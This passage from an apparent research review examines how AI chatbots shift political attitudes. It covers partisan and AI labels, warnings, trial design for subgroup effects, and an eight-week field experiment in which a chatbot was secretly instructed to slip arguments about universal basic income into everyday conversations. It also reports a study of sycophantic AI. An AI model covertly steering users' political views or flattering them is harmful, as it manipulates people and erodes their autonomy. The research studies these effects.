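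An AI can also adopt a party's way of speaking without any statement about its bias. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role‑playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write messages in the language of Democrats or Republicans without naming a party. The messages argued for and against three statements about vaccine mandates, rigged elections and deportations. The researchers tested them on 4,955 Americans.

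On average, messages in the style of the reader's own party were not significantly more persuasive than those in the style of the other party. The advantage was 1.7 points for arguments supporting a statement (p = 0.11) and 0.6 points for arguments against it (p = 0.60). It was larger for claims that American elections are rigged (4.3 points) and for arguments against vaccine mandates (3.7 points).

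But readers correctly identified the intended party only 46 per cent of the time. The experiment therefore tested partisan language more than beliefs about the source, so its small average effects do not contradict the results of the explicit bias warnings.

### Labels that identify the source

Telling people that a message comes from an AI seems to make little difference to how much it persuades them. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as paying college athletes. They attributed the message to an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or gave no source.

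The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label (confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0) and by −1.0 points compared with the human label (−2.9 to 0.8). Most participants believed the label, so disbelief does not explain the result. The label's effect did not vary significantly by party, education, knowledge of the policy or experience with AI, but older people responded less well to the AI label than to the human one. Effects were also smaller among older people in Poland, although participants there knew in every condition that they were talking with an AI.

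An AI label made no detectable difference to persuasion in a conversation either. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, support for a policy rose by 12.6 points in the control group and by 13.1 points when the chatbot disclosed that it was an AI and carried the European Union's label for AI-generated content. An equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is smaller than a limit chosen in advance, ruled out a difference of more than 3.7 points between the groups. Almost 98 per cent of the label group remembered the label.

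Two trials on false beliefs compared an AI source with a supposedly human one and reached different conclusions. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with GPT-4o, which the researchers introduced as either an AI or an "expert". They found no significant difference in how much belief fell. But "expert" did not explicitly mean a human. When asked for comments later, only 45 per cent of people in that group clearly described their partner as human, and 21 per cent suspected an AI.

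Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, used a more explicit deception. Participants with negative attitudes toward COVID-19 vaccines discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI. The researchers introduced it as either an AI or a person, such as a trainee journalist, and the version presented as human included spelling mistakes and delays. Compared with an unrelated conversation, belief fell by 13.8 points with the human label and 7.9 points with the AI label.

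That 5.9-point difference is uncertain because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people from the human-label group for doubting that their partner was human. The 182 who remained may have been more trusting in general. If the excluded people had responded like the AI-label group, the difference would have been about 4.0 points. If they had not changed their minds at all, it would have been about 1.4 points.

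The remaining difference may come from the topic, since people may be more cautious about health information from an AI. Participants also rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, and those who saw their partner as neutral changed their minds more. Ballot and colleagues suggest that attitudes toward AI had become more negative since the earlier trial. Testing this would require repeating the same experiment over time, because the two trials also differed in topic, participants and use of deception.

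A model's country of origin is another possible cue. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, in *The persuasive power of large language models* (April 2026), introduced GPT-4o to 403 Americans as either the American "DiscoveryAI" or the Chinese "ZhengheAI". The model argued against each person's position on government surveillance or on whether social media makes people stupid. Participants moved about 10 points toward the AI's position on average, and the shift did not differ significantly between the two labels.

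Before the conversation, people trusted the Chinese model's goodwill and integrity less (by 0.26 SD), but trusted its competence no less. The equivalence test ruled out only differences in persuasion of about 5 points or more (a rough calculation from the study's effect sizes). That is nearly half the average effect, so the trial could have missed a reduction as large as the one from the partisan warnings.

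### Warnings about persuasion

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned participants that language models can be instructed to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the other, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The AI argued against participants' initial positions unless those were near the middle of the scale.

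The warning reduced attitude change by 1.8 points in the first experiment (confidence interval 0.7 to 2.9) and by 3.2 points in the second (−0.04 to 6.5). Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the AI would support, but this made no significant further difference. Participants could probably work out the AI's side anyway once the conversation began.

Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut persuasion by 48 per cent (37 to 60) across both experiments. But the average reduction was 2.1 points, and the control groups moved by about 8.4 points on average, which would suggest a cut of only a quarter. The two percentages differ because they weight the experiments and topics differently, so neither is clearly the right summary. There is good evidence that the warnings reduced persuasion, but it is less certain that they halved it.

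General trust in AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could be due to chance (−2.4 to 0.7). The warning apparently made people more cautious about the conversation without making them much less trusting of AI in general.

Other evidence on warnings is mixed. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* also reports that disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent reduced persuasion, while the AI label did not. In the conspiracy trials, a notice that the AI would try to change people's minds had no detectable effect, but given the interval (from 6.1 points less correction to 2.5 points more), the notice could still have halved the correction.

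*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three labels on 2,610 people who used an AI that tended to flatter or agree with them. A label that only identified it as an AI did not change how people saw it. Warnings about its flattery lowered trust in its morality and performance by 0.11 to 0.18 SD, but did not reduce its influence on people. One possible reason is that people have less incentive to look for faults in an answer that supports what they already think.

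### Why a partisan cue matters when an AI label does not

The table shows how much each cue changed persuasion or correction, as a percentage of the effect without the cue. Negative numbers are reductions. The percentages are approximate because several trials measured persuasion only as a change from people's first answers.

| Trial | Cue | Change in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | AI label instead of no label | +1% (−18 to +20) |
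| Gallegos and colleagues | AI label instead of human label | −11% (−30 to +8) |
| *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* | AI label instead of no label | 0% (−16 to +17, 90% interval) |
| Ballot and colleagues | AI label instead of human label | −43% (−67 to −19), after exclusions |
| Costello and colleagues | Notice that the AI will try to persuade | −16% (−56 to +23) |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Longer warning of partisan bias | −28% (−40 to −16) |
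| Orchinik and Rand | Warning that AI may persuade selectively | −48% (−60 to −37) |

A plain AI label fairly clearly reduces persuasion less than a partisan warning does. The warning reduced persuasion by 28 per cent, and the intervals for AI labels compared with no label exclude a reduction that large. The evidence is less conclusive when AI labels are compared with a human source, because the interval in the study by Gallegos and colleagues just includes a 28 per cent reduction.

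A likely explanation is that the effective warnings gave people a reason to expect one-sided arguments, while the AI label did not. Bayes' rule shows how even a slight suspicion can matter. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that economists are right about tax cuts. They expect an unbiased source to argue for the economists' view 80 per cent of the time if that view is right and 20 per cent of the time if it is wrong. A biased source would argue for it either way.

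| Suspected chance that the source is biased | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the economists' view afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 50% |
| 11% | 2.9 | 42% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 27% |

In this example, an 11 per cent suspicion of bias cuts the change in belief from 30 points to about 22, roughly the same proportional reduction as the longer partisan warning produced. Learning that the source is an AI would change nothing if the person had no view on which side AI systems favour. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, most people who received no warning did not have strong opinions about ChatGPT's political bias.

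Another explanation is motivated reasoning, in which mentioning the other party makes people want to resist. The extra arguing in the transcripts fits this explanation. But the warning did not have a detectably larger effect on strong partisans, and Orchinik and Rand reduced persuasion without mentioning a party. A warning can therefore work without party conflict, although party conflict may add to the effect.

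A loss of general trust in AI explains very little of the result. The longer partisan warning lowered general trust by only 0.10 SD, which would be 0.2 steps on the seven-point scale in the conspiracy trials even if one SD were as much as two steps. At 2.1 points of correction per step, the predicted loss of correction is about 0.4 points, or roughly 3 per cent of the effect of a full conversation. The warning's actual effect was about nine times as large as this predicted loss.

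General trust may therefore help predict who changes their mind, even if it is not the main thing a warning changes. People's beliefs about a particular source on a particular subject may matter more. This would also explain how the label "Chinese" could lower trust in a model's goodwill without detectably reducing its persuasiveness, since the label did not indicate which side of a debate about social media the model would favour.

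### AI as a party issue

Effects measured before people associate AI with a party may not last. Gallegos and colleagues collected their data in 2024 and chose policies that did not divide the parties. DiGiuseppe and Robison point out that Trump has since attacked "woke" AI, while prominent Democrats have criticised models for reproducing biases against social groups. Among their participants who saw no warning, Republicans were already more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party.

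The effect of such claims is hard to predict from one short warning. People read the warning immediately before the conversation, which may have made it more powerful than a political speech they heard weeks earlier. But it did not come from a politician they supported, and they saw it only once. In an earlier experiment on health policy that DiGiuseppe and Robison describe, a hostile partisan setting reduced the effect of information from 6 to 3 percentage points. Repeated attacks on AI companies might create similar conditions, though people who use a chatbot every day may learn to rely on their own experience of it.

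If only one party came to distrust the model, an average across parties would hide much of the change. Suppose only Republicans came to see ChatGPT as biased, and they reacted as participants did to the longer warning. Agreement with a false economic belief would then fall by 1.20 points among Democrats and 0.86 among Republicans. In a sample with equal numbers of each, the average reduction would shrink only from 1.20 to 1.03 points, even though the effect would now clearly depend on party.

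Republicans and Democrats might also come to distrust different models. Republicans would then be harder to persuade in a trial of one model, and Democrats in a trial of another, even if both groups were equally open to the arguments. Researchers could separate distrust of a model from resistance to its arguments by randomly assigning the model name that participants see while keeping the arguments the same.

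## Designing and analysing trials by group

Most trials of AI persuasion recruit enough people to measure an average effect, but too few to show reliably whether the effect differs between groups. As a result, the confidence intervals for many estimated differences between groups include both zero and a large difference. Researchers can test for these differences more reliably if they choose the groups before the trial and recruit enough people in each.

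### The sample size for a difference

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will produce a statistically significant result when an effect of a given size is real. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent, which requires a true effect about 2.8 times the standard error of its estimate. The standard error measures how much the estimate would vary by chance if researchers repeated the trial.

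The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), gives the formulas. Suppose that half of N participants talk with an AI persuader, the other half have a neutral conversation, and answers have a standard deviation of σ. The standard error of the average effect is then 2σ/√N. To detect an effect of 0.2 SD, the trial needs:

0.2σ = 2.8 × 2σ/√N, so √N = 28 and N = 784

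Now suppose that half the participants support a policy and half oppose it, and researchers want to know whether the AI moves one side further. Each side's effect rests on only half the sample, and the difference between the two effects contains the uncertainty of both. Its standard error is 4σ/√N, twice that of the average effect. To detect a difference of 0.1 SD, the trial needs:

0.1σ = 2.8 × 4σ/√N, so √N = 112 and N = 12,544

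Doubling the standard error multiplies the required sample by four, and detecting an effect half as large multiplies it by four again, so the trial needs 16 times as many people.

The second factor depends on how much the groups really differ. The average effect is 0.2 SD in every row of the table, and 784 people are enough to detect it.

| Effect on each half of the sample | Difference | People needed to detect the difference |
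|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 0.15 SD | 0.1 SD | about 12,500 |
| 0.30 and 0.10 SD | 0.2 SD | about 3,100 |
| 0.40 and 0 SD | 0.4 SD | about 780 |

If the AI persuaded one side and had no effect on the other, a trial large enough to detect the average would also detect the difference. Ordinary trials are most likely to miss moderate differences, where both sides move in the same direction but one moves further.

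The research-methods blog Data Colada gives a less encouraging figure for an effect that disappears in one group, because its calculation starts from a trial of people who do respond to the treatment. Suppose a trial needs 100 undecided voters to detect an AI's effect on them. Showing that the effect disappears among committed voters would take at least 400 people, half undecided and half committed. If the effect were 70 per cent smaller among committed voters instead of absent, it would take about 800.

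Researchers sometimes acknowledge this limit when planning a study. *Foreign influencer operations* (2026) describes an experiment on how TikTok videos affect Americans' views of China. Its simulations suggested that about 500 people would be enough to detect average effects among those assigned particular videos, but that detecting differences by prior affinity for China would take more. By Gelman's rule, detecting a difference half as large as the average effect would take about 8,000 people.

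Low power also exaggerates the differences that reach significance. A trial with 80 per cent power for its average effect has only 10 per cent power for a difference between groups half that size. In Gelman's simulation of such a trial, the significant estimates averaged more than three times the true difference, because only unusually large estimates could reach significance.

The US election trial had more power than that, but its interaction of 0.8 points per SD of prior preference may still be an overestimate. Lin and colleagues report a standard error of 0.37 for the interaction. If the true interaction were 0.4 points, only about one such trial in five would produce a significant estimate, and the significant estimates would average more than 0.9 points.

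### Savings from the first answer

As in the US election trial, adjusting for prior attitude reduces the number of people needed. If first and final answers have a correlation of r, the share of the variation left over after adjustment is 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.9, that share is 0.19, so the trial needs only 19 per cent as many people:

- for an average effect of 0.2 SD, 784 × 0.19 = about 150 people
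- for a difference of 0.1 SD between the two halves, 12,544 × 0.19 = about 2,400 people.

A correlation of 0.9 is realistic for candidate preferences. The Canadian trial's R-squared of 0.80 implies roughly that correlation, and the figure for the US trial is about 0.97. However, adjustment does not change the ratio of 16 between the two tasks.

Real effects can also be much smaller than 0.2 SD. The US effect of 2.9 points was only about 0.07 SD because preferences for Harris or Trump varied so widely. By a rough calculation from the trial's standard errors, detecting that average effect would take about 420 people, and detecting a difference in effect half that size between two equal-sized groups would take about 6,700. The trial had 2,306 people, which was more than enough to detect the average effect but far too few to detect the difference between groups.

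Asking for an opinion beforehand may also change how people respond. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared designs with and without a pre-treatment opinion question in six studies and found that they tended to give the same results. In their larger test, Jordan and colleagues found that asking beforehand typically cut standard errors by about half but made measured effects about 20 per cent smaller (confidence interval 11.5 to 28.5). On those figures, a trial with the earlier question still needs only about 40 per cent as many people as one without it for the same power.

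The shrinkage may be a greater problem for differences between groups. In one experiment by Jordan and colleagues, participants learned that Democrats tend to favour importing prescription drugs from Canada and Republicans tend to oppose it. The researchers measured how much this information widened the gap between the parties, an interaction effect. Asking for participants' opinions first reduced the estimate by 25 to 56 per cent in three samples, although only the largest reduction was statistically significant.

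If people with firm opinions feel more pressure to repeat their first answer, asking for their opinion before the AI tries to persuade them would also make them look more resistant to AI than they are. Putting more questions between the two measurements did not reduce the shrinkage in Jordan and colleagues' surveys. Researchers can also record prior attitudes in a separate survey days or weeks earlier, as Guess and Coppock did, though opinions may change in the meantime.

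### Unplanned searches

Researchers who have recorded a dozen characteristics of participants can easily test them all. If none of them affected persuasion and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5 per cent level would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent.

Costello and colleagues found the difference between women and men in Study 2 through a search of this kind. The conversation with the AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 17.3 points among women and 8.9 among men, a difference of 8.3 points (confidence interval 2.8 to 13.9). They corrected for their twelve tests with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by twelve, the next by eleven, and so on. The adjusted p-value for this difference was 0.042.

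Three other studies with nearly the same procedure did not show it:

| Study | How much further women moved than men |
|---|---|
| Study 2, 2026 | 8.3 points (2.8 to 13.9) |
| Study 1, 2026 (no control group) | 0.2 points (−2.4 to 2.7) |
| First experiment, 2024 | 0.1 points (−5.0 to 5.3) |
| Second experiment, 2024 | 1.0 points (−2.9 to 4.9) |

Averaging the two 2024 experiments, weighted by precision, gives a difference of 0.7 points (−2.4 to 3.8). Costello and colleagues decline to interpret the result from Study 2, which seems right because the other studies make a general difference of 8 points very unlikely. Study 2 could also have exaggerated a small real difference, because any estimate below about 5.6 points would not have been significant even before the correction.

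Repeating a test on new participants is a better check on whether a particular result is real than Holm's method, which only limits the chance of any false positives across the whole set of tests. The researchers here already had comparable data, but a team with only one trial might have reported that AI corrects women's beliefs twice as effectively as men's.

Researchers searching for differences between groups can also find false ones by trying several ways of forming the groups. Costello and colleagues tested whether the effects of their conditions varied with the subject of the conspiracy theory. Sorting the theories into eight groups gave a p-value of 0.10, while two other ways of sorting them gave 0.016 and 0.81. Someone who tried all three and reported only the p-value of 0.016 would appear to have good evidence that the subject matters.

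Testing related questions together can guard against false positives. Participants in Study 2 answered four questions about earlier doubts and counterarguments, including whether the arguments they had heard were weak. Tested one at a time, two of the questions seemed to predict how well the full conversation worked. But a joint test of all four, covering both the conversation and the single message, showed no sign that any of them mattered (p = 0.87). This is another reason to be cautious about the apparently smaller effect among people who had found past counterarguments weak.

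Many differences between groups reported in other fields have also been false, exaggerated or impossible to replicate, according to *How Not to Fool Ourselves About Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* (2025), a review with examples from education research. One of its main recommendations is to look for differences only when the way the treatment works gives a reason to expect them. Prior attitude meets that standard better than most characteristics, because several theories of persuasion predict that it matters. Researchers can still test it in many ways, so they should specify the groups and the test before they see the results.

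### Choosing groups before the trial

Lin and colleagues stratified their Massachusetts trial, on the ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, by participants' support for the measure. Participants rated their support from 0 (strongly no) to 100 (strongly yes), and the researchers used the ratings to divide 501 people into three strata. They then randomly assigned people in each stratum to one of two conversations specific to that stratum.

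| Stratum and first rating | Conversations compared | People in each | Difference in final support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong opponents, below 20 | AI arguing for yes, neutral AI | 50 and 49 | 14.8 points toward yes (6.0 to 23.7) |
| Middle group, 20 to 80 | AI arguing for yes, AI arguing for no | 95 and 98 | 22.7 points apart (17.0 to 28.5) |
| Strong supporters, above 80 | AI arguing for no, neutral AI | 107 and 102 | 5.6 points toward no (2.3 to 8.9) |

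Vargiu and Nai summarise these results as persuasion effects "reaching double digits", which is true of the strong opponents, but the strong supporters moved only 5.6 points. The 22.7 points in the middle group combine persuasion in both directions, as does the headline effect in the US election trial.

Lin and colleagues specified their analysis of the strata before seeing the results. Without such a plan, researchers could try cut-offs of 10 and 90, 20 and 80, or 30 and 70, then report whichever gave the clearest difference.

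Dividing people into groups discards information, because a first rating of 81 counts the same as one of 100. If ratings follow a bell curve and the effect changes steadily along the scale, detecting that change would take about 8,000 people with a regression on the exact ratings, compared with 12,500 when comparing the upper and lower halves.

Strata are more useful when the effect does not change steadily with prior attitude. An AI might move people in the middle a lot and people at both ends very little, and a straight line fitted to the data could then show no relationship between prior attitude and the effect. A trial can recruit and randomly assign people by stratum and still analyse their exact ratings.

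### Recruiting and randomising within strata

An ordinary sample may contain few people from the group researchers most want to study. Strong opponents made up only a fifth of the Massachusetts sample. After adjustment for first ratings, their final answers also varied more than those of strong supporters, with SDs of about 22 and 12 points respectively, estimated from the standard errors. Some opponents may have changed their ratings a lot while others hardly changed theirs.

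As a result, most of the uncertainty about the difference between opponents and supporters comes from the opponents. The standard error of that difference is about 4.7 points. These rough calculations show how other samples would have changed it:

| Strong opponents | Strong supporters | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 99 (actual) | 209 (actual) | 4.7 |
| 99 | 418 | 4.6 |
| 198 | 209 | 3.6 |
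| 199 | 109 | 3.9 |

Adding 209 supporters would have left the standard error almost unchanged, while adding 99 opponents would have cut it by a quarter. The last row has the same total number of participants as the actual trial, so choosing participants differently would have lowered the standard error even without recruiting more.

To recruit such a sample, researchers can run a short screening survey and stop inviting people to a stratum once it is full. If one person in five is a strong opponent, researchers need to screen about 1,000 people to find 199 strong opponents. Each stratum also needs its own comparison group because of regression to the mean.

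The next step is to randomise people separately within each stratum, for example by shuffling equal numbers of assignments to the AI and the neutral conversation. This barely improves precision in large strata. If chance split 100 people into groups of 40 and 60, the standard error would be only about 2 per cent larger than with groups of 50. Equal numbers matter more in very small strata, where one condition might otherwise get almost nobody. Randomising within strata also lets researchers use different conversations in different strata, as Lin and colleagues did.

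### Which argument each group hears

In the Massachusetts trial, strong opponents of legalisation heard only arguments for it and strong supporters heard only arguments against it, which creates the same problem as in the experiments by Argyle and colleagues. Opponents may therefore have shifted more because they were more open to persuasion or because the case for legalisation was stronger.

The middle group had no neutral conversation for comparison, so its results can't show how much of the 22.7 points came from the AI arguing for yes. It might be 18 points or only 5.

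A fuller design, like the one Fisher and colleagues used with Democrats and Republicans, would randomly assign people in every stratum to an AI arguing for yes, an AI arguing for no, or a neutral conversation. If 501 people were divided equally among the nine combinations of stratum and condition, each would have about 56. This design would estimate the effect of the yes arguments on strong opponents about as precisely as the actual trial did, but it would estimate the effect of the no arguments on supporters less precisely.

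Some of the extra comparisons would still be hard to interpret, because a ceiling effect could hide the yes arguments' influence on strong supporters. Lin and colleagues avoided that problem by arguing only against people with strong opinions. Their design is a reasonable way to test whether AI can move such people, but it is less suited to comparing how persuadable the two sides are.

### Testing the difference itself

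It is a mistake to compare groups by checking which effects are statistically significant, as the debates with GPT-4 and the results on social support for conspiracy theories showed.

In another example, from Costello and colleagues, the effect of the single message was 4.0 points smaller for each additional SD of the conspiracy theory's importance (p = 0.004), and the effect of the full conversation was 2.4 points smaller (p = 0.11). Only the first figure was significant, but the two did not differ clearly in a direct test (p = 0.38).

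In Massachusetts, the same mistake could lead to the opposite conclusion. The effects on strong opponents and strong supporters were both significant, each with a p-value of 0.001, so the groups might appear to have responded alike. Yet opponents moved 9.3 points further toward the AI's side. The standard error of this difference comes from combining the standard errors of the two effects:

√(4.44² + 1.68²) = 4.7 points

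The confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 18.6 points, and the p-value is almost exactly 0.05. Both figures are calculated from the published estimates because Lin and colleagues did not report a test of the difference. They suggest that opponents moved further, but the true gap could be very small or twice the estimate.

Stronger evidence comes from a second question in the same trial, which asked participants to rate their attitude toward legalising psychedelics rather than say how they would vote on the measure. Strong opponents moved 17.2 points toward the AI's side and strong supporters 5.1, a difference of 12.0 points (3.0 to 21.0 by the same calculation). The same people answered both questions in the same session, so the second result is not an independent replication, but it makes chance a less likely explanation for the gap.

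Even a precise estimate of the difference between strata would not describe the treatment effect for everyone in them. An observed interaction captures only part of the variation in treatment effects, according to teaching slides from Northwestern University.

### Partial pooling

When some strata are small, their estimates can be extreme by chance. Partial pooling reduces this problem by moving each group's estimate toward the average across groups, with larger adjustments for less certain estimates. In a simple version:

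pooled estimate = overall average + w × (group's own estimate − overall average)

The weight w is τ²/(τ² + SE²), where τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across groups and SE is the standard error of the group's own estimate. If the groups' true effects are nearly identical, w is close to 0 and every group's adjusted estimate is close to the overall average. If a group's own estimate is very precise, w is close to 1 and the estimate hardly changes.

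Applying this to the Massachusetts trial requires a figure for the middle group that is comparable with the others. Splitting the group's 22.7 points equally between the two AIs gives 11.4 points each. The actual split can't be determined from the trial, but if half the group is assigned to each AI, the average shift toward the AI's side is 11.4 points for any split, because the two shifts add up to 22.7 points.

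Suppose the true effects differ between strata with a standard deviation of 5 points. The overall precision-weighted average is then 10.0 points.

| Stratum | Own estimate | Standard error | Weight | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong opponents | 14.8 | 4.4 | 0.56 | 12.7 |
| Middle group | 11.4 | 1.5 | 0.92 | 11.3 |
| Strong supporters | 5.6 | 1.7 | 0.90 | 6.0 |

Pooling narrows the gap between opponents and supporters from 9.3 points to 6.7. Most of this comes from the opponents' estimate, which was the least certain. The other two estimates hardly change.

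The result depends on the assumed 5 points, and three strata are too few to estimate that figure well. Partial pooling works better in trials with many groups, such as the 15 political questions in Orchinik and Rand's second experiment. It can hide a real exception because it treats an unusual result in a small group as partly due to chance, so researchers should publish the separate estimates too.

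### Reweighting to a population

The average effect in a trial depends on who took part. If strong opponents and strong supporters respond differently, two trials of the same AI can produce different averages because they recruited different proportions of each. A trial that deliberately recruits extra opponents will produce an average weighted towards their responses.

Reweighting corrects for it by multiplying each stratum's effect by that stratum's share of the population of interest, then adding the results. The Massachusetts sample was 20 per cent strong opponents, 39 per cent middle group and 42 per cent strong supporters (the shares exceed 100 because of rounding). With 11.4 points for the middle group, the sample average is:

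(99 × 14.8 + 193 × 11.4 + 209 × 5.6) / 501 = 9.6 points

The table compares this with two invented populations. The averages and their confidence intervals are again calculations from the published estimates.

| Population | Strong opponents | Middle group | Strong supporters | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial sample | 20% | 39% | 42% | 9.6 (7.2 to 12.1) |
| Mostly supporters | 20% | 20% | 60% | 8.6 (5.9 to 11.3) |
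| Few supporters | 40% | 40% | 20% | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) |

The average is about a third larger in the last population than in the mostly supportive one, although the AI has the same effect within each stratum. The last estimate is also the least certain, because 40 per cent of its weight falls on strong opponents and the trial included only 99 of them.

To use real shares, researchers would need a representative survey that asked the same question on the same scale. They would also have to assume that volunteers in each stratum respond like other people with similar opinions. Strong opponents who agree to take online surveys may be more willing to hear the other side than those who don't, and reweighting by prior attitude cannot correct for that.

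The averages also depend on which side the AI takes. They apply when the AI argues against everyone with a strong opinion, and argues for yes with half of the middle group and for no with the other half. A campaign for legalisation would argue only for yes, even with people who already agreed, and the trial did not measure how those people would respond. If the yes arguments raised support by 2 points among strong supporters and 11.4 points in the middle group, the average gain for yes in the population with mostly supporters would be 6.4 points instead of 8.6.

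## Who meets AI persuasion in ordinary use

Researchers can reweight a trial's results to match the opinions of a wider population, but everyone in the trial still had the conversation, usually because they were paid to. In ordinary use, people choose what to discuss with a chatbot, and they seldom choose politics. Prior attitudes may therefore influence who raises a subject in the first place and what the chatbot tells them.

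### Eight weeks with a hidden agenda

For the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla built a chatbot platform with features such as web search and voice conversations. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used the platform for four weeks before the treatment began. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

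For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. The other 1,738 used the ordinary version. In the final survey, 632 of those 1,738 had one conversation in which the model openly argued against their view of UBI, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

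The researchers secretly instructed the model to raise UBI at most once per conversation, and only where it fitted naturally, such as in a discussion of jobs, taxes or automation. It would then add a sentence or two for or against the policy. The researchers chose UBI because it relates to many everyday subjects and because politicians have said little about it, so they expected attitudes to be easy to change.

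Three questions, each on a 5-point scale, measured those attitudes. Eight weeks of unobtrusive persuasion moved people 0.034 SD toward the chatbot's side (confidence interval 0.00 to 0.07), or about 0.05 points on the scale. A single open conversation moved them 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41), or about half a point.

One question was about a payment of $1,500 a month. If the payment had been a ballot proposal, with neutral answers counted as votes against, unobtrusive persuasion would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) and the open conversation by 21 points (17 to 25).

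The unobtrusive effect is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which checks only for movement in the expected direction (p = 0.025). The researchers had planned that test in advance. None of the weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected an effect.

Unlike ordinary users, participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, so they probably gave the chatbot more opportunities to persuade them.

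### The effect of assignment and the effect on people reached

Of the people assigned to the persuasive version, 40 per cent never had a conversation in which it mentioned UBI. After five weeks the figure had been about two thirds, so the researchers added an economic news story and economic topic suggestions to the home page in all three groups. They estimate that without these additions, reaching the same number of people would have taken another 11 weeks.

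The figure of 0.034 SD is an intention-to-treat effect, an average over everyone assigned to the persuasive version, including those who never encountered its argument. It estimates what a company could achieve by changing a chatbot's instructions, but it is a poor measure of how well the argument worked on those who encountered it.

Comparing people who met the argument with people who didn't would not answer that question, because those who talk more about money and work may already differ in their views on UBI. Instead, researchers divide the effect of assignment by the increase in exposure that assignment caused. Here, assignment raised the share of people who had at least one conversation arguing the intended side by 51 percentage points:

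effect on people reached = 0.034 / 0.51 = about 0.07 SD

The published estimate, from unrounded figures, is 0.068 SD (0.00 to 0.14). It assumes that the secret instructions changed attitudes only through conversations in which the chatbot took the intended side. In some conversations, the chatbot mentioned UBI without clearly taking that side. If those mentions also changed attitudes, the estimate is too high.

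### Why one open conversation did more

The open conversation had roughly ten times the effect of being assigned to the unobtrusive chatbot. A factor of about two arises because the unobtrusive argument did not reach everyone assigned to the chatbot. The open conversation was still about five times as effective as the unobtrusive argument was among the people it reached.

Timing may explain part of the remaining difference. Participants reported their views immediately after the open conversation, but some had seen the unobtrusive argument weeks before the final survey. The estimated effects are higher for the respondents, about a quarter of the total, who wrote something within a day of that survey that gave the chatbot an opening to raise UBI.

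| Group | Effect toward the AI's side |
|---|---|
| Everyone assigned to the unobtrusive chatbot | 0.034 SD |
| People who met its argument | 0.068 SD |
| The same estimate, among people with an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.14 SD |
| People assigned to one open conversation | 0.36 SD |

The estimate in the third row is uncertain, with an interval from about 0.04 to 0.24 SD. It describes people who happened to discuss suitable subjects just before the survey, and they may have been easier to persuade for other reasons.

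Prior attitudes are a poor explanation for the tenfold gap between the two methods, because the researchers matched people on their views of UBI before randomising them. A third of each group opposed the policy, and both versions of the AI argued against each person's own position.

The strength of the message is a better explanation. The sentences that named UBI came to 54 words in a typical unobtrusive conversation and 212 in the open one. People who encountered the argument did so in two or three conversations on average, so they probably read about 150 such words over eight weeks. That is most of the open conversation's total, yet the effect was about a fifth as large, which suggests that the quantity of text was not the main problem. In an open conversation, a model can develop a case and answer objections, whereas the unobtrusive version had to make its point in passing and return to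 the person's question.

Secrecy itself does not seem to have been the obstacle. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. They secretly instructed it either to argue that social media benefits mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD more than the balanced one, a difference that fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and close to zero after nine. The topic was different and the researchers had not preregistered the test, but the result shows that a hidden agenda can persuade people when they discuss the subject directly.

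Velez and colleagues also report that the effect was no larger among people with greater expected exposure. They used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would have an opportunity to persuade them. People in the top third of predicted opportunities went on to have 1.9 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.8 in the bottom third, but the effect changed by only −0.003 SD for each additional SD of predicted opportunities (interval from −0.045 to 0.038).

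However, the test was too imprecise to be conclusive. If persuasion had grown in proportion to the number of conversations, the expected figure would be only about 0.014 when roughly calculated, which is well inside that interval.

### Results by prior attitude and trust

The unobtrusive chatbot moved opponents of UBI further than supporters, while the open conversation did the reverse. The exposure figures in the table include a few neutral participants whom the researchers assigned to a side at random.

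| | Opponents of UBI | Supporters of UBI |
|---|---|---|
| Argument they received | For UBI | Against UBI |
| Share who met any mention of UBI | 65% | 56% |
| Average conversations mentioning UBI | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Effect of eight weeks of unobtrusive persuasion | 0.057 SD | 0.022 SD |
| Effect of one open conversation | 0.22 SD | 0.42 SD |

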